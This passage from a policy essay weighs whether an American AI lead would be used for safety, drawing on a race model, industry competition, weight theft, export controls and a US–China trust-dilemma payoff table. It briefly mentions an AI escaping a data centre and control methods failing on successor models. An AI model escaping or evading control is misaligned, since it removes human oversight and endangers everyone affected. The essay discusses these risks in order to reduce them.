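| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
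| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ, because cutting corners then gains a team less relative to skill. Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own abilities and skill matters a great deal. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

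Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, gains a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

### How well the model fits

Companies can compare their models on public benchmarks, so the present race looks most like the case in which all abilities are public. The match is imperfect because companies hold back some models and nobody knows how much ability it will take to build superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues likewise noted in 2013 that researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

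Some of the model's assumptions favor the argument for a lead. In the model, speed only helps a team win the race, so the leader uses all of its lead to improve safety. A real company also earns money and attracts investors by releasing products sooner. The model's race also ends with the first powerful AI, whereas Anthropic expects an open-ended competition in which less carefully built systems could still follow.

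We can apply the model to a lead measured in months by dividing the lead by the time that full precautions would take. If full precautions took 24 months and enmity were 1, a six-month lead would allow a safety level of 0.25 and an 18-month lead would allow 0.75. If they took ten years, a 24-month lead would allow only 0.2. The same lead would therefore allow much more safety if alignment needs a year or two of extra work, as Amodei thinks, than if it needs many years.

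In the model, trying to get ahead could also backfire. If a campaign to beat China increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to about 0.33.

### Competition among American companies

The leading AI company's closest rival may be in the same country. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of American companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently ahead.

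Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but we can let it vary. Suppose the leading American company is 0.4 ahead of its Chinese rival, with an enmity of 0.8, and 0.05 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.2. With only the Chinese rival, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5, but competition from the other American company lowers that to 0.25. Doubling the lead over the Chinese company would change nothing, because the other American company would be as close as before.

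American companies could slow down together, but Amodei says some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. The leading companies have already weakened their promises to pause on their own. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government can punish the bank. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

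Amodei thinks companies can also push each other to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He says Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

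Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth speeding everyone up. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place. Competition for staff probably does spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a company may be much less willing to copy a rival's decision to delay its best model for six months.

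A national lead would be much more useful if the government made every American company wait at the same time, because none would then lose ground to another. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that might allow this.

### Theft and open release

A Chinese developer that stole an American model's weights could wipe out the lead in a day. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about the dangers of racing to superintelligence, that no project can be perfectly secure against a capable state. Spies can bribe or blackmail staff, or recruit sympathisers. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project.

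Much stricter security, such as disconnecting computers from outside networks and watching employees closely, might drive away good researchers. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which an enemy could destroy more easily.

Theft is a greater risk for a cautious leader, because the weights stay on its servers while it tests the model. If the chance of theft were 3% a month, a company that waited a year would have about a 31% chance of having its model stolen. The thief might then use the model without finishing the tests. A company that feared this would have a reason to hurry, unless it improved its security first.

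Some safety rules would help prevent the theft of American models. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights. The measures that keep spies out of a data centre can also make it harder for an AI to escape.

American companies can also give away their lead by publishing model weights, which Chinese developers can build on for free. The useful lead is therefore only the gap between the best closed model and the best one anyone can download. When Chinese companies publish strong models, the United States may have only a few months to prepare for what criminals could do with them, even if it controls its own models well. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, which would give defenders more time.

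### How China might respond

The United States introduced broad limits on chip exports in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as one half of a strategy to promote American developers and slow China's progress.

A common worry is that the export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would shorten an American lead in the long run. Anthropic replies that China started its large chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies also say that a shortage of computing power is holding them back. This is fairly good evidence that the controls slow China down, but it doesn't show much about how Chinese companies treat safety when they are behind. A company short of chips might cut its safety testing first, because testing uses chips too.

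It is also unclear how much bargaining power a lead provides. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If he is right about what China would accept, Washington would have to offer to give up some of its lead. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the export controls in place during talks.

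Some cooperation has been possible despite the controls. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The same month, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported an angry response to Amodei's first essay. But Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and such comments are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

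The most dangerous response would be military. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that the American lead depends on, so a war there could destroy that lead.

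### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume, as many supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong motive to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader could finish its AI project. A project that size would be hard to hide. A rival that did not understand the stakes might not attack, but it would not be racing either. If the rival held off because it thought it could still win, the race would be too close for the leader to spend much time on safety.

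If the same beliefs are true, losing control of AI is also more likely. Rivals normally catch up when progress is gradual, so one country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast. Control methods that worked on one model might then fail on its successor, and engineers would have little time to find new ones. A lead might therefore be hardest to use for safety when it mattered most militarily. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient system could give the few people who controlled it enough power to end American democracy.

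They describe the choice facing the two countries as a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Their example uses these payoffs, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations.

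The case for holding back depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 10 or more, racing would always be the better choice. People who want an American lead usually think that winning would be very good, so they would accept a payoff as low as 2 only if they already accepted that the race is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman say.

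Anthropic's argument also depends less on a decisive victory than the one Katzke and Futerman criticize, since Anthropic expects a long competition. Their criticism still partly applies, because in an earlier essay, which they quote, Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government might sensibly race despite the danger. In their example, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate militarily. American leaders consider all these outcomes equally bad, so the United States goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it should hold back if its own chance of losing control were 30%. Leaders who underestimated that risk could therefore race when they should stop.

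*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Each side would need some way to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres that satellites can see. Checking would become harder if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with far less computing power.

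### What safety rules would cost

Even without an agreement, the United States could take many precautions and keep most of its lead. Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that a large company could run the tests for dangerous abilities called for in recent safety bills for about $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training a model like GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the figure to about 1%, and he allows another 1% for stricter rules later. With that 2% total, an American advantage of ten to one in computing power would fall to about 9.8 to one.

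Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost would shorten the lead by three to six days. Ten rules that each added 10% to costs would shorten it by five to ten months, about as long as the present lead. His estimate therefore supports the kind of rules he describes, but not unlimited regulation.

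Chip sales to China could shrink the American lead far more than safety tests would, so anyone who opposes the tests for fear of losing the race has more reason to oppose the sales. Alexander cites projections in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. One proposal to sell advanced chips to China would have cut the ratio to about two.

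A compulsory pause would probably shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese companies partly depend on copying American models and would have less to copy. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### What a lead is worth if nobody spends it

In the earlier invented example, humanity had a 54% chance of surviving superintelligence if its builder was careful and a 42% chance if the builder was careless. If hurry made both the American and Chinese builders careless, the chance would be 42% whichever country was a year ahead. The lead would still determine who controlled the system if it obeyed, but would not make it more likely to obey.

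It can be reasonable to save a lead for later. Researchers may learn more about alignment from stronger models, so a few months of study could be more useful just before the most dangerous stage than they are today. But the lead helps only if companies eventually use the time for caution. If hurrying to build up the lead lowers the chance of survival by 3 percentage points, and using it for caution would add 12, the lead is worth having only if companies are more than 25% likely to use it this way. A company could make that more likely by announcing in advance which test results would make it stop, and a government could do more by requiring all its companies to stop on the same results.
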